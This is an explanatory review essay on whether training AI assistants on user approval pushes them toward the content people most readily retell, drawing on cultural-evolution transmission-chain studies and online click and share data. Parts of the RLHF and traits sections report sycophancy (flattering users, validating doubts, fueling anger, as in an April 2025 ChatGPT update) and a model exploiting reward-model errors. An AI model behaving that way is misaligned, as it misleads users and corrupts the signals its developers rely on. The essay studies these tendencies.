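# Do AI assistants trained on user approval drift toward the stories people most readily pass on?

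## Cultural attractors, and how assistants are trained on approval

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot are language models, programs that learn to continue text from very large amounts of writing. Their developers then train them further to give answers people approve of, as judged by raters who compare answers or users who tap a thumbs-up button. Psychologists and anthropologists have long studied which stories people remember and retell, and they repeatedly find threats, bad news, gossip and stereotypes among them. Training on approval might push assistants toward the same material, or it might push them elsewhere, because people may like to hear different things from an assistant than they tell each other.

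Suppose a user asks an assistant for a short summary of a local news story. In the story, a water company has found a solvent above the legal limit in two of its forty wells. It has shut both, and tap water across the town still tests clean. The company's director is the brother-in-law of the official who signed the last inspection report. An accurate summary can open with the solvent, the family tie or the clean tap water, and a reader who stops after the first sentence will get a different impression of the events from each.

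Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 news articles from 15 US outlets, using the summary features of Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet. The summaries toned down the emotion in the news more often than they heightened it. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56.1% received a calmer summary, while only 2.3% of articles without anger received an angry one. The difference was much smaller for fear. Summaries reduced it for 21.2% of fearful articles and added it for 11.7% of the others, and in Comet the two rates were 17% and 14%. Fear is probably the measure that matters most for a story about contaminated wells, and the summaries toned it down only slightly overall.

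Results for older models are more mixed. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that summaries of news interviews shifted in both directions at similar rates. Roughly 7% to 9% turned a neutral interview negative, and a slightly larger share turned a negative one neutral. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) tested 27 summarization models for framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission, and often found more of it than in summaries by people. Neither these two studies nor the browser audit establishes where the leaning comes from. Xia and colleagues audited finished products, so the softening could come from approval training, from instructions the browser makers wrote, or from condensing a long article into a few flat sentences.

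### Content bias

A content bias is a tendency to notice, remember or pass on some kinds of information more than others because of their content. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, gives the examples of information about social relationships and emotionally salient material, and stresses that "bias" is meant in the statistical sense of "nonrandom", which implies no fault. A person who remembers the solvent but forgets the number of wells has a content bias, and that bias may well be useful.

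*Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* (2022), a review of the research on people, separates three points at which the bias can act: choosing to receive information, storing and recalling it, and choosing to pass it on. Some biases seem to work mainly through attention and memory, others mainly through the decision to share. Later sections cover the retelling experiments behind this. The distinction matters for assistants because approving an answer differs from all three acts. A rater who prefers one summary to another has both in front of them, need not remember either, and will usually tell nobody about it. So a strong bias in human memory is only indirect evidence of the same bias in human ratings.

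### Selection and transformation

Content can come to dominate a population of stories in two ways. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, illustrate them with baby names and Cinderella. Parents pick a name from those already in circulation and copy it exactly, so a name spreads by selection, because more people choose it. Hardly anyone repeats Cinderella word for word. Each teller rebuilds the tale, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother keep reappearing, perhaps because they are so easy to remember. This second process, transformation, can keep a story stable even when every retelling is inaccurate.

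The anthropologist Dan Sperber built a theory of culture on this second route in his 1996 book *Explaining Culture*. He called the forms that retellings converge on "cultural attractors". In *Cultural Attractors*, Claidière and Sperber (2024) show how memory can affect both routes. People may choose the more memorable of two versions they have heard, or may unknowingly make their own version more memorable as they tell it. *Culture without copying or selection* (Acerbi, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2021) gives a clearer example of transformation, taken from language. When Hawaiian speakers borrow English words, the sounds b and f both turn into p, and r turns into l, whatever the word. The same team also simulated 100 items scattered over a square, with each new item starting from a randomly chosen older one and tending to land nearer the centre. The population became stable without accurate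 copying or any preference for better items.

Sperber described an attractor as "an abstract, statistical construct". The causes are whatever makes people change stories in a common direction, not the attractor itself. But Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, found that researchers had used the word for four different things: a pattern in how individuals transform what they learn, a point around which versions cluster, a version that is becoming more common, and an equilibrium where the whole population settles.

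Buskell separates these with a model of smoking that Claidière and Sperber published earlier. Each new generation chooses older smokers to learn from, preferring those who smoke ten cigarettes a day, but learners tend to shift toward five or twenty-five. Without the preference about whom to learn from, the population gathers at five and twenty-five. When that preference is strong, the population gathers at ten, even though learners don't tend to shift toward that number. Someone who saw only the final population could easily mistake ten for an attractor, when the actual cause is the preference about whom to learn from.

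A cultural attractor, in the sense most useful for assistants and closest to Sperber's own, is a form toward which stories or ideas tend to change as they are passed on, whatever form they started in. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) applies a version of this idea to text that models write. It estimates where a property such as positivity ends up after many retellings and how strongly it is pulled there.

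Both routes are at work in an assistant. Summarizing the story about the wells transforms it. Training on approval looks more like selection, since it makes some of the answers the model already produces more likely and others less so. Selection in training can therefore lead the assistant to transform stories in a consistent direction when people use it. But selection needs variety to work on, as Acerbi and Mesoudi explain for culture. If no sampled summary opens with the brother-in-law, raters who like gossip have little to reward.

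### How approval training works

Approval training is any training that makes an assistant's answers score higher on human ratings, on thumbs-up clicks or on a model of them. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe, which comes down to these steps:

1. The developer starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text and then, from example answers, how to respond to questions. Its distribution of answers at this point is the base policy.
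2. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people say which they prefer. In a deployed product, thumbs or other reactions can take the place of comparisons.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
4. The assistant writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This repeats many times.

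The reward model is only an imitation of human judgment, and an assistant that chases its score without restraint may end up exploiting its errors. Developers therefore usually charge a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In the form that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents, training maximizes the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the assistant in training, π_ref is the reference model (often the base policy), and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions of answers are. The number β sets the price of moving. Word by word, the cost is approximately β times the difference between the logarithms of the two models' probabilities. If the assistant now gives a word a probability of 0.4 where the reference model gave it 0.1, the difference is about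 1.39, and with β at 0.1 the word costs about 0.14 points of reward. The penalty is indifferent to content. It preserves a leaning toward alarming openings just as faithfully as it preserves good grammar, unless the reward is high enough to pay for a change.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps at Meta, with hearts in place of thumbs. Users of the Meta AI chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The team trained a reward model on a million labelled responses to predict which would get a heart, then trained an assistant on that prediction together with scores for helpfulness and safety, with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, and the most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. However, hearts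 were concentrated in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often gave them to end a chat warmly, so a rater comparing two news summaries may well reward something else.

User approval is also only one part of how a modern assistant is trained. Lambert places it within post-training, the methods that turn a raw language model into a product, alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, safety, adherence to the company's written rules and whether users like the answers among the things its reward signals have to cover. A difference between a raw model and the finished assistant can come from any of these. Only a comparison that changes the approval signal and holds the rest fixed can isolate the effect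 of approval, and Han and colleagues' test comes close to that.

### Traits, drift and sycophancy

A trait is a measurable property of an answer. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, define it through a scoring function s(x, a), which assigns a number to each pair of prompt x and answer a. The trait level at training step t is then the average score over the answers the model gives at that step:

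T_t = Σ Pr_t(x, a) · s(x, a)

For the story about the wells, s could be 1 if the summary's first sentence mentions the solvent and 0 otherwise. If 30 of 100 sampled summaries open that way before approval training and 42 do afterwards, the trait level has risen from 0.30 to 0.42. Drift is a change in the average level of a trait across training steps or model releases, measured on the same prompts. Soubki and colleagues show that such changes obey the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that a later section explains.

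Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgment. It need not be reassuring. If a town's tap water tests clean, an assistant that agrees with a resident who insists the whole town has been poisoned is being sycophantic, while one that tells a worried resident the test result is reassuring them truthfully. OpenAI's account of an April 2025 ChatGPT update also counts "validating doubts" and "fueling anger" as sycophancy, alongside flattery. Researchers need a narrower definition to measure it. Soubki and colleagues gave a small model arithmetic questions with a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and checked how much more often it picked that answer than when the prompt suggested a different wrong one.

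Drift is a change in the model itself, so it shows up in fresh conversations. Over a long exchange, an assistant may also agree more and more with an insistent user or grow steadily gloomier, but only the text in front of it has changed, and a new conversation starts again from the old level. To detect drift, one can give two releases the same opening prompts and compare their average responses. In the year after OpenAI launched GPT‑4o in ChatGPT in May 2024, it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each with new post-training, so there were many chances to make this comparison. Even a difference between fresh conversations may not come from training. When OpenAI wanted to tone down the April update quickly, it first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.

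### Three hypotheses

Three hypotheses about where an assistant's leanings come from make different predictions for a model compared before and after approval training.

The inheritance hypothesis holds that assistants pick up human content biases from the text they learn from, because people write more about some things than others. On this view, the model already favours the solvent and the brother-in-law before any rater sees a summary, and approval training leaves that bias roughly unchanged.

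Under the amplification hypothesis, raters share the tastes of people who retell stories. They prefer summaries that include a threat or scandal, perhaps because these seem more informative, and training strengthens an existing leaning toward such content.

According to the redirection hypothesis, training on approval favours agreement, reassurance, neutrality and neat resolution over the content people most readily pass on. The summary would come to emphasise the clean tap water, or offer a balanced sentence about ongoing monitoring, even if the same raters would tell their neighbours about the solvent.

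| Hypothesis | Threat, bad news, gossip and stereotypes before approval training | The same content afterwards | Agreement, reassurance, neutrality and neat endings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Favoured | About the same | About the same |
| Amplification | Favoured | Higher | No firm prediction |
| Redirection | No firm prediction | Same or lower | Higher |

These possibilities are not mutually exclusive. Inheritance and redirection could both be true if a model already favors threatening content before approval training, which then masks that bias. Amplification could occur for gossip but not for fear. The traits grouped under redirection also need not change together. An assistant cannot both stay neutral and agree with a user who has taken a side, so calmer news summaries are weak evidence about whether assistants flatter. An assistant that agrees with a frightened or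 furious user will also express more fear and anger, which a crude count of negative words could mistake for amplification. A fair test therefore needs prompts both from users who are upset and from users who are not.

Training on approval can also increase a trait that raters aren't looking for. Soubki and colleagues trained a toy model with a reward that depended only on the quality of an answer. A separate trait increased in runs where it happened to go with quality and decreased in runs where it went against it. If summaries that open with the danger also tend to be more specific, raters who care only about specificity could still amplify that kind of opening.

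Most of the available observations are of models after approval training. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield found in 2023 that ChatGPT, retelling stories in a chain, showed several human-like biases, including one toward threats. Because ChatGPT had already been through approval training, that result fits inheritance and amplification about equally well. "Before" also takes some care to define. Han and colleagues started from a Llama model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, so a human bias in the original text could have faded or grown before any hearts were counted.

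## Experiments with people: what survives retelling

A transmission chain is a controlled version of the telephone game. One person reads a story and retells it from memory, then each person after that retells only the version they received. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett devised the method and described it in his 1932 book *Remembering*, using material including Native American folk tales and accounts of sporting events. *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* (Mesoudi and Whiten, 2008) reports that Bartlett's texts shrank to little more than their gist, and that people changed what was left to fit what they already knew. Bartlett's English participants dropped supernatural events in the folk tales that made no sense to them, or replaced them with something familiar. The folk tales still survived better than the other material,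 and Bartlett thought this was because people already knew how such a story goes.

He concluded that remembering is mostly reconstruction. Mesoudi and Whiten see this as strong support for Sperber's account of cultural attractors, because people who have to rebuild a story can easily rebuild it in a direction that suits them.

### How researchers build and score a chain

A modern experiment runs many chains in parallel from the same text. Researchers divide the original into small units of meaning called propositions. The story about the contaminated wells might yield "the company found a solvent", "the company shut two wells", "the tap water tests clean" and "the director is the official's brother-in-law". A coder checks which propositions remain after each retelling. Researchers then compare the share that survives, either between different kinds of content within one story or between two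 versions of a story that differ in a single detail. If the original was ambiguous, coders can also record how people resolved the ambiguity.

Coders differ in how strict they are. In one experiment, a participant lost a point for accuracy for writing that a man would "divorce" his wife when the original had him "leave" her. Most later researchers accept any wording that keeps the meaning.

Each person in a chain can only retell what the previous person wrote, so the retellings in a chain are not independent. Forty people in ten chains are therefore closer to ten observations than to forty, and many classic experiments are about that size.

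Chains can magnify small biases. If people keep 80% of the threatening details and 70% of the neutral ones in each retelling, the difference is easy to miss after one, but after four, 41% of the threatening details remain and only 24% of the neutral ones. Real chains lose material less steadily, and most of the change comes at the first step, as Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) note in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* about the human experiments whose stories they reused.

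### Gossip and everyday encounters

In *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission*, Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar (2006) passed three short paragraphs along ten chains of four people. One was gossip about a student called Nancy, who was pregnant by her married professor. He had promised to leave his wife and now refused to see Nancy. Another paragraph covered Nancy's studies, her parents' jobs and her part-time work in a bookshop, and the third described Denver. People passed on the gossip more fully and more accurately than either of the other paragraphs.

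But the gossip was the only paragraph with a plot, and plots are easier to remember than lists of facts. For a second experiment, the team rewrote the other two paragraphs as sequences of cause and effect. In one, Nancy's alarm clock breaks, and she runs to a lecture and finds the room empty. In the other, dry summers in Colorado lead to forest fires. The team also added an ordinary encounter, in which Nancy gets lost on the way to a swimming pool and an old man asks a bus driver for directions on her behalf. The gossip and the swimming pool story both survived retelling better than the stories about the alarm clock and the fires, and did not differ significantly from each other. People seemed to be good at retelling how others deal with each other, and making the story scandalous added little.

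*Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, raises the good objection that people may have been responding to the plot, since the swimming-pool story ends with a problem solved and the alarm-clock story ends in failure. It describes a partial replication with 40 students, again in ten chains of four, that added versions in which Nancy succeeds on her own, for instance by borrowing a bicycle and reaching her lecture on time. Success made no significant difference to how much of the story survived. However, the ordinary encounter did not clearly beat the stories about Nancy alone either, and the gossip did significantly better than the encounter, which is close to the reverse of the 2006 result. Both experiments were small, and the dissertation used slightly longer texts and looser coding, so it is hard to say which is nearer the truth.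 Participants remembered Nancy's solutions unusually well. Of those who remembered anything of the stories in which she succeeds, 84% recalled how she did it.

Gossip has also done well in a more natural setting. McGuigan and Cubillo (2013), in *Information transmission in young children*, gave each of four children aged 10 or 11 one piece of gossip and one piece of general knowledge during ordinary class time, and let both spread through the children's two groups. The gossip spread better than the general knowledge.

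### Bad news and danger

In the largest of the classic chain experiments, reported in *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) had 92 chains of four people retell a story about a girl flying to Australia. Some events were clearly bad, such as having to sit near a man with a cold, and some were clearly good, such as a move to business class. Others were ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, either to help her or to steal it. The bad events survived better than the good ones, and the ambiguous events became increasingly negative as the story moved down the chain.

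The ambiguous events are the better evidence for an attractor. Forgetting good news only selects among the original details, but participants also turned ambiguous events into bad news that was not in the original. A resident who hears that an official "signed the last report" for his brother-in-law's company might similarly retell it as a cover-up. The team had also expected anxious people to pass on more bad news. According to *The sky is falling*, a Cognition and Culture journal-club post on the paper, they used videos to raise or lower participants' anxiety, but raising it made no difference.

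Timothy Blaine and Pascal Boyer argued in 2018 that people want to pass on information about danger, rather than bad news in general. Their abstract, posted on the blog Marginal Revolution in 2017, reports three chain studies and a fourth in which people chose what to find out. The volunteers read about products such as hair dye, running shoes and acne medication, according to the American Council on Science and Health. The statements about the shoes included a warning that the strap could cause sprained ankles, another that the fabric might smell, and a description of how the company analyses the way its customers run. Participants picked which statements to pass on to a friend who was thinking of buying the product, and did not have to memorize any of them.

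Participants picked the threats more often than positive, neutral or merely unpleasant statements, even when the text described the threats as very unlikely. Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior* presents this as evidence against a general taste for negative information. The setting may explain part of the preference. Someone advising a friend about shoes has an obvious reason to mention sprained ankles, but might not mention them when telling an anecdote.

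### Stereotypes and ghosts

In a 2000 experiment by Yoshihisa Kashima, people retold a story along chains about a couple giving a dinner party. Some details fit gender stereotypes, such as the wife cooking and the husband inviting his boss in the hope of a promotion, while others went against them, such as the wife going out for drinks with friends beforehand. Early members of each chain remembered the counter-stereotypical details better, but the stereotypical ones survived more faithfully over the whole chain. *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission* reports a similar reversal in a 2016 experiment by M.B. Hunzaker, in which people at first recalled unexpected content better, but the text then drifted toward what they expected.

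The likely reason is that people remember differently when they are talking to someone. In 2006 Anthony Lyons and Kashima compared chains in which people wrote down what they recalled with chains in which they were communicating with the next person. Stereotypical details had an advantage only when people were communicating. A familiar detail needs no explaining, so it is convenient to include even if the speaker remembers an odd one better. Meta-analyses of individual memory disagree. The review cites one from 1994 that found a small advantage for stereotypical information, and two from 1992 that found a slight advantage for unexpected information.

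In 2001, Justin Barrett and Melanie Nyhof tested how well people pass on minimally counterintuitive concepts, which break a few basic expectations about the kind of thing they describe. A ghost, for instance, thinks and wishes like a person but passes through walls. Something can also be bizarre, meaning very unusual, without breaking any such expectation. Barrett and Nyhof sent descriptions of living things, objects and agents along chains of people, and the counterintuitive ones were preserved more accurately than the ordinary or bizarre ones. In separate memory tests, Boyer and Charles Ramble found a similar advantage among people in France, Nepal and Gabon, which makes this one of the few content biases with support well outside the English-speaking world.

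This seems to contradict Bartlett, whose participants dropped the supernatural parts. Mesoudi and Whiten point out that a broken expectation is striking only to someone who holds it, and that too many broken expectations make a story harder to remember. Critics such as Afzal Upal go further, arguing from their own experiments that a strange element helps only when it contributes to the text's coherence. To Bartlett's participants, the ghosts may well have had no role in the plot.

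### Several biases in one story

Most experiments test one bias at a time. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021) tested several at once, along with the prestige of the storyteller's accent. A professional author wrote two creation myths of about 850 words each, using the mix of content the team had found in real ones. In one, an abandoned child shapes a rugged landscape. In the other, two jealous siblings compete for the friendship of the people they have made. The final sample was 163 people in the UK and the US. After listening to each myth, they played a distracting game for about five minutes and then retold the myth aloud. Overall, they recalled 14.3% of the propositions.

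The team reports its results as odds ratios. The odds of recall are the chance of recalling a proposition divided by the chance of not recalling it, and an odds ratio is the factor by which some property multiplies those odds. For a proposition that would otherwise have a 10% chance of recall, the estimates work out roughly as follows:

| Property | Odds ratio | Chance of recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10% |
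| High-prestige accent | 1.16 | 11% |
| Relevant to survival | 1.86 | 17% |
| Breaks an expectation about biology | 7.56 | 46% |

Negative emotion and social information fell between the last two. Positive emotion and moral content had no reliable effect. The figure for biology, which covers events such as a character's chin hairs turning into spiders, is very uncertain (95% interval 3.9 to 14.6).

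Content, prestige, demographics and the other measured factors together explained only about 11% of the variation in recall. Adding the differences between individual participants and between individual propositions raised that to 52%. A negative, social sentence can still be forgettable. The study covers a single retelling, so it cannot show whether these differences would grow over a chain of retellings.

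### Receiving, remembering and passing on

In an ordinary chain, participants don't choose what to read or whether to repeat it. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas criticized earlier work for this in 2014 and proposed testing receiving, remembering and passing on a story as separate phases.

Eriksson and Coultas tested the idea on disgust in urban legends. Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg had reported in 2001 that people were more willing to pass on a story the more disgusting it was. Eriksson and Coultas found this too. People also preferred to read legends with more disgusting headlines and retold the more disgusting versions better, so disgust had an advantage in every phase. Two years later, Eriksson and Coultas worked with Mícheál de Barra to compare American and Indian participants. The Americans again preferred to share disgusting stories, but the Indians preferred to share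 stories that evoked happiness or surprise, and disgust did not help them remember a story.

Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, made the most direct comparison between memory and sharing. He wrote three short news-like stories, each in two versions, one neutral and one with a single negative, threatening or disgusting detail. For example, the neutral version of a story about a hospital outbreak mentions only person-to-person contact, while the disgusting version says the infection came from contaminated faeces in the toilets. He ran 60 chains of three people for each version, 1,080 people in all, and asked another 1,200 whether they would share the stories online, either anonymously or with friends. He registered the design in advance and ran everything twice.

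The next table lists experiments that bear on more than one phase. A dash marks a phase outside the experiment.

| Experiment | Content | Choosing to receive | Remembering | Choosing to pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eriksson and Coultas (2014) | Disgust | Advantage | Advantage | Advantage |
| Eriksson, Coultas and de Barra (2016), Indian sample | Disgust | – | No advantage | No advantage |
| Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn (2015) | Social information, against survival information | No difference | Advantage | No difference |
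| Blaine and Boyer (2018) | Threat | Advantage | – | Advantage |
| Acerbi | Negative | – | Advantage | Advantage |
| Acerbi | Threat | – | Advantage | No difference |
| Acerbi | Disgust | – | No difference | No difference with friends, disadvantage when anonymous |

Blaine and Boyer found that people chose to pass on threats, but Acerbi found that they did not. The settings were quite different. Blaine and Boyer's participants were helping a friend with a purchase, while Acerbi's were deciding whether to post a story on social media. Acerbi's participants were reluctant to share anything. Across all the stories, they agreed to share 18% of the time when the audience was their friends and 27% of the time when they could post anonymously. People may not think a threat to a stranger in the news is worth repeating, even if it is easy to remember.

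The listener also affects which stories people pass on. The 2022 review describes an experiment by Nicolas Fay and colleagues in which people favoured negative content only when the listener was absent. The team explains this by people's desire to make a good impression on the person in front of them. Van Leeuwen, Parren and colleagues (2018), in *Individual Choose-to-Transmit Decisions...*, found that Americans were readier to tell emotional stories to friends than to strangers or to people they disliked. According to the review, their participants leaned toward positive stories with strangers.

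The appeal of gossip also depends on whom it is about. In *Who Do We Tell and Whom Do We Tell On?*, McAndrew, Bell and Garcia had students rank twelve pieces of gossip. The students especially valued damaging news about rivals and good news about friends and lovers.

Fay's result may be the most relevant to assistants, because an assistant always answers someone who is present and may well judge the answer. If people soften bad news for such a listener and the listener appreciates it, approval training could reward assistants for doing the same, which would fit the redirection hypothesis. But this is an argument by analogy, because Fay's team measured what speakers chose to say and didn't test what listeners preferred.

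### Evolutionary explanations

The usual explanation for a bias toward danger is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Suppose that heeding a warning costs h, whether or not it is true, and that ignoring a true warning costs D. Heeding it then pays whenever the probability p that it is true satisfies

p · D > h

If the harm is a hundred times as bad as taking the precaution, any warning with more than a 1% chance of being true is worth heeding. Most of the warnings a sensible person heeds could then be false. Blaine and Boyer rely on this kind of reasoning, which psychologists call error management, and it fits their finding that people passed on even very unlikely threats.

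One theory holds that human intelligence evolved largely to handle alliances, rivalries and obligations within groups, so people should be good at remembering social information, such as who did what to whom. Robin Dunbar added that language arose partly so that people could keep track of each other through gossip, which suggests that gossip should be more memorable than other social information. The 2006 experiments supported the broader claim but not Dunbar's. The results of the Edinburgh replication leaned towards Dunbar's claim instead.

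Stereotypes seem to need a different explanation. The 2022 review suggests that biases which once protected people from harm should mainly affect attention and memory, while biases that help people get along or be understood should affect what they choose to tell. This would explain why stereotypical details survived well only in Lyons and Kashima's communicating chains. The review calls this division hypothetical, though, because researchers have mostly studied threat in memory experiments and have rarely tested the same content in every phase.

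An evolutionary history is also hard to infer from a retelling experiment. James Nairne and his colleagues showed that people remember words better after rating how useful each would be for surviving in a foreign grassland, and a 2019 systematic review supported the idea that survival threat causes the effect. But the advantage did not appear in an experiment with a more modern scenario. Van Leeuwen and colleagues tested whether people share information about threats to win social support, and concluded that none of the major theories easily explained their results. The difference between Indian and American participants shows that culture matters too. ChatGPT, which did not evolve by natural selection, favoured similar content when Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave it some of the same stories.

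For the question about assistants, how widely people share a bias matters more than where it came from. Raters everywhere would probably have an evolved bias, but a learned one could vary with where a developer recruits raters.

### How far to trust the results

Most chain studies represent each bias with only one or two stories. Recruiting more people makes the estimate for that story more precise, but it cannot show that another negative story would do equally well. Acerbi acknowledges that participants rated the difference between the negative and neutral versions of a story as larger than the corresponding differences for his other two stories, and that this alone may have helped negative content do better.

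His results also depend on how he measured survival. In the main analysis, he scored how much of the whole story survived, assuming that one gripping detail makes the rest more memorable. When he scored only the detail that differed between the versions, the advantage for threat disappeared and one for disgust appeared. Only the negative story had an advantage on both measures. The choice of measure matters for assistants because a summary that opens with the solvent is quite different from one that is more complete because the solvent made the story vivid.

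Negative content also tends to be more surprising or more exciting than the content researchers compare it with. When Joseph Stubbersfield and colleagues compared urban legends that evoke different emotions, the strength of the emotional response, not the particular emotion, predicted how faithfully people retold them. Acerbi compared negative stories with neutral ones, so his result could reflect a preference for emotion in general. Bebbington's experiment is less open to this objection because it compared bad events with good ones. Surprise doesn't obviously explain its result either, since a free upgrade to business class is surely rarer than a fellow passenger with a cold.

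Another objection is that real listeners interrupt, ask questions and show boredom, while a participant typing a story for an unknown successor gets none of that feedback. Only some experimenters tell participants that somebody else will read their version. This difference matters a lot if stereotypes depend on the wish to communicate. The participants are also mostly Western, and even within one country the average can hide opposite tendencies, since older adults often remember positive material better than negative.

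Replications have been few and mixed. When Acerbi counted his original experiments and their exact repeats separately, the version with the emotional detail did better in four of six chain comparisons but in only two of twelve sharing comparisons. The 2022 review, which does not calculate an average effect, finds more consistent evidence for attention and memory than for the decision to share. The advantage for bad news in retelling has the strongest support. It appeared in 92 chains, in Berl's creation myths and in Acerbi's repeated experiment. There is much weaker evidence that gossip has an advantage over ordinary social information, or that disgust has one outside the United States.

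### From retelling to rating

Which details remain at the end of a chain is a poor guide to whether anyone likes the result. Berl's participants lost about six-sevenths of each myth, and a reader who saw both versions might well prefer the original. Appeal can also affect sharing without affecting memory. Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier found in 2020 that framing arguments for vaccination positively made people more willing to share them but did not make them more memorable.

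A few experiments come closer to measuring approval. In *Faking the news* (2018), Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn let participants keep the text in front of them and invited them to make it more appealing to the next reader. Their changes still reflected familiar content biases, but the changes show what people think others will like, and people could be wrong about that. In *The impact of insufficient sleep on the serial reproduction of information* (2025), participants rated from 1 to 9 how surprising and interesting they found each story they had just retold. Interest is closer to approval, although someone can find a story about poisoned water gripping and still prefer a calmer summary of it.

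The most suggestive evidence comes from *Threat-related information suggests competence* (Boyer and Parren, 2015). In five studies, people compared two sources of information, only one of which mentioned a danger, and tended to judge that one more knowledgeable. A rater comparing two summaries of the story about the wells might similarly think the one that opens with the solvent is better informed, which would favour amplification. However, Boyer and Parren asked about knowledge, and a rater may also reward tact, balance or relief.

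A direct test would pair the final version from each of many chains with a summary of the same original that is equally long and accurate but keeps different details. Readers who had not taken part in the chains would then say which of the two they would rather receive. The lengths should match because readers might otherwise prefer whichever version contains more information.

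## Field data and surveys: what people click, share and say they value

Clicking on a story, sharing it and approving of it are different acts. A click shows that the story caught someone's attention, usually before they had read it. People share with an audience in mind. Approval is a judgment that something was good or worth having, and it can stay private. The amplification hypothesis holds only if approval favours roughly the same content as attention and sharing do. This can be tested, because news sites and social media platforms record millions of clicks and shares, and a few research teams have asked users what they wanted to see.

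### Clicks

The website Upworthy, a pioneer of clickbait, tested headlines by showing different ones for the same story to random groups of visitors. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, with 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. They used a standard dictionary to count positive words such as "love" and negative ones such as "wrong" and "awful". In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

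These are relative changes, and they are small. The average headline drew a click from 1.39% of the people who saw it, so one more negative word would add roughly three clicks per 10,000 views. Still, Upworthy's visitors clicked more on negative wording even though the site presented itself as a source of positive news.

In the Upworthy data, words related to sadness raised clicks, those related to joy lowered them, and those related to anger had no clear effect. Words related to fear lowered clicks, although the team had predicted they would raise them. These results support an attraction to bad news in general but not to danger. Blaine and Boyer concluded the reverse from their experiments with product warnings.

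The main finding has held up well on the same data. Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, reported that 22% of its tests may not have assigned visitors at random, probably because a server stored one version of a page and showed it to every visitor for a while. When Robertson's team left those tests out, the results were nearly identical. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, used language models instead of word counts to classify headlines by meaning. They again found that negative headlines got more clicks, but not that positive ones got fewer. Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, found in 43,932 Upworthy headlines that wording about group identity adds to the effect of negativity.

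It is much less clear that the finding applies to other sites. *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint that draws on more than 150,000 headline experiments, found no average effect of negative wording across 398 news platforms worldwide, though the platforms differed a lot. Follow-up experiments traced the difference to readers' goals. Readers who wanted credible information tended to see negative wording as an attempt to manipulate them and engaged less, while those who wanted to enjoy themselves could find it more appealing. Someone who asks an assistant about contaminated wells in their town presumably wants credible information, so an alarming summary might not even get more clicks.

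### Shares and reactions

Berger and Milkman (2011), in *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, tracked all 6,956 articles that appeared on the *New York Times* home page from the end of August to the end of November 2008, and found that one in five reached the paper's list of most e-mailed articles. Software counted the positive and negative words in every article, and human coders rated 2,566 of the articles for specific emotions. The next table shows how much an article's estimated probability of making the list changes when it scores one standard deviation above average on one property, with its other properties and its placement held constant.

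| Property of the article | Change in probability of making the list |
|---|---|
| Evokes anger | +34% |
| Evokes awe | +30% |
| Practically useful | +30% |
| Evokes anxiety | +21% |
| More positive than negative words | +13% |
| Evokes sadness | −16% |

Berger and Milkman explain the pattern by arousal, meaning how worked up a story gets the reader. Anger, anxiety and awe all make people want to do something, while sadness makes them less inclined to act. In a small experiment that supports this, 45 people read about an airline that had damaged a band's guitars. Those who read the more infuriating version rated their willingness to share it at 5.7 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for those who read the milder one.

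Sadness raised clicks at Upworthy but lowered sharing at the *Times*. Fear-related words also lowered clicks at Upworthy, while *Times* articles that provoked anxiety were shared more. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the results differ because clicking is private, while people share partly to show others who they are. That may be right, but the studies also differ in period, audience and method. The three months Berger and Milkman studied included a financial crash and a presidential election, which could have made articles that provoked anxiety unusually useful to pass on.

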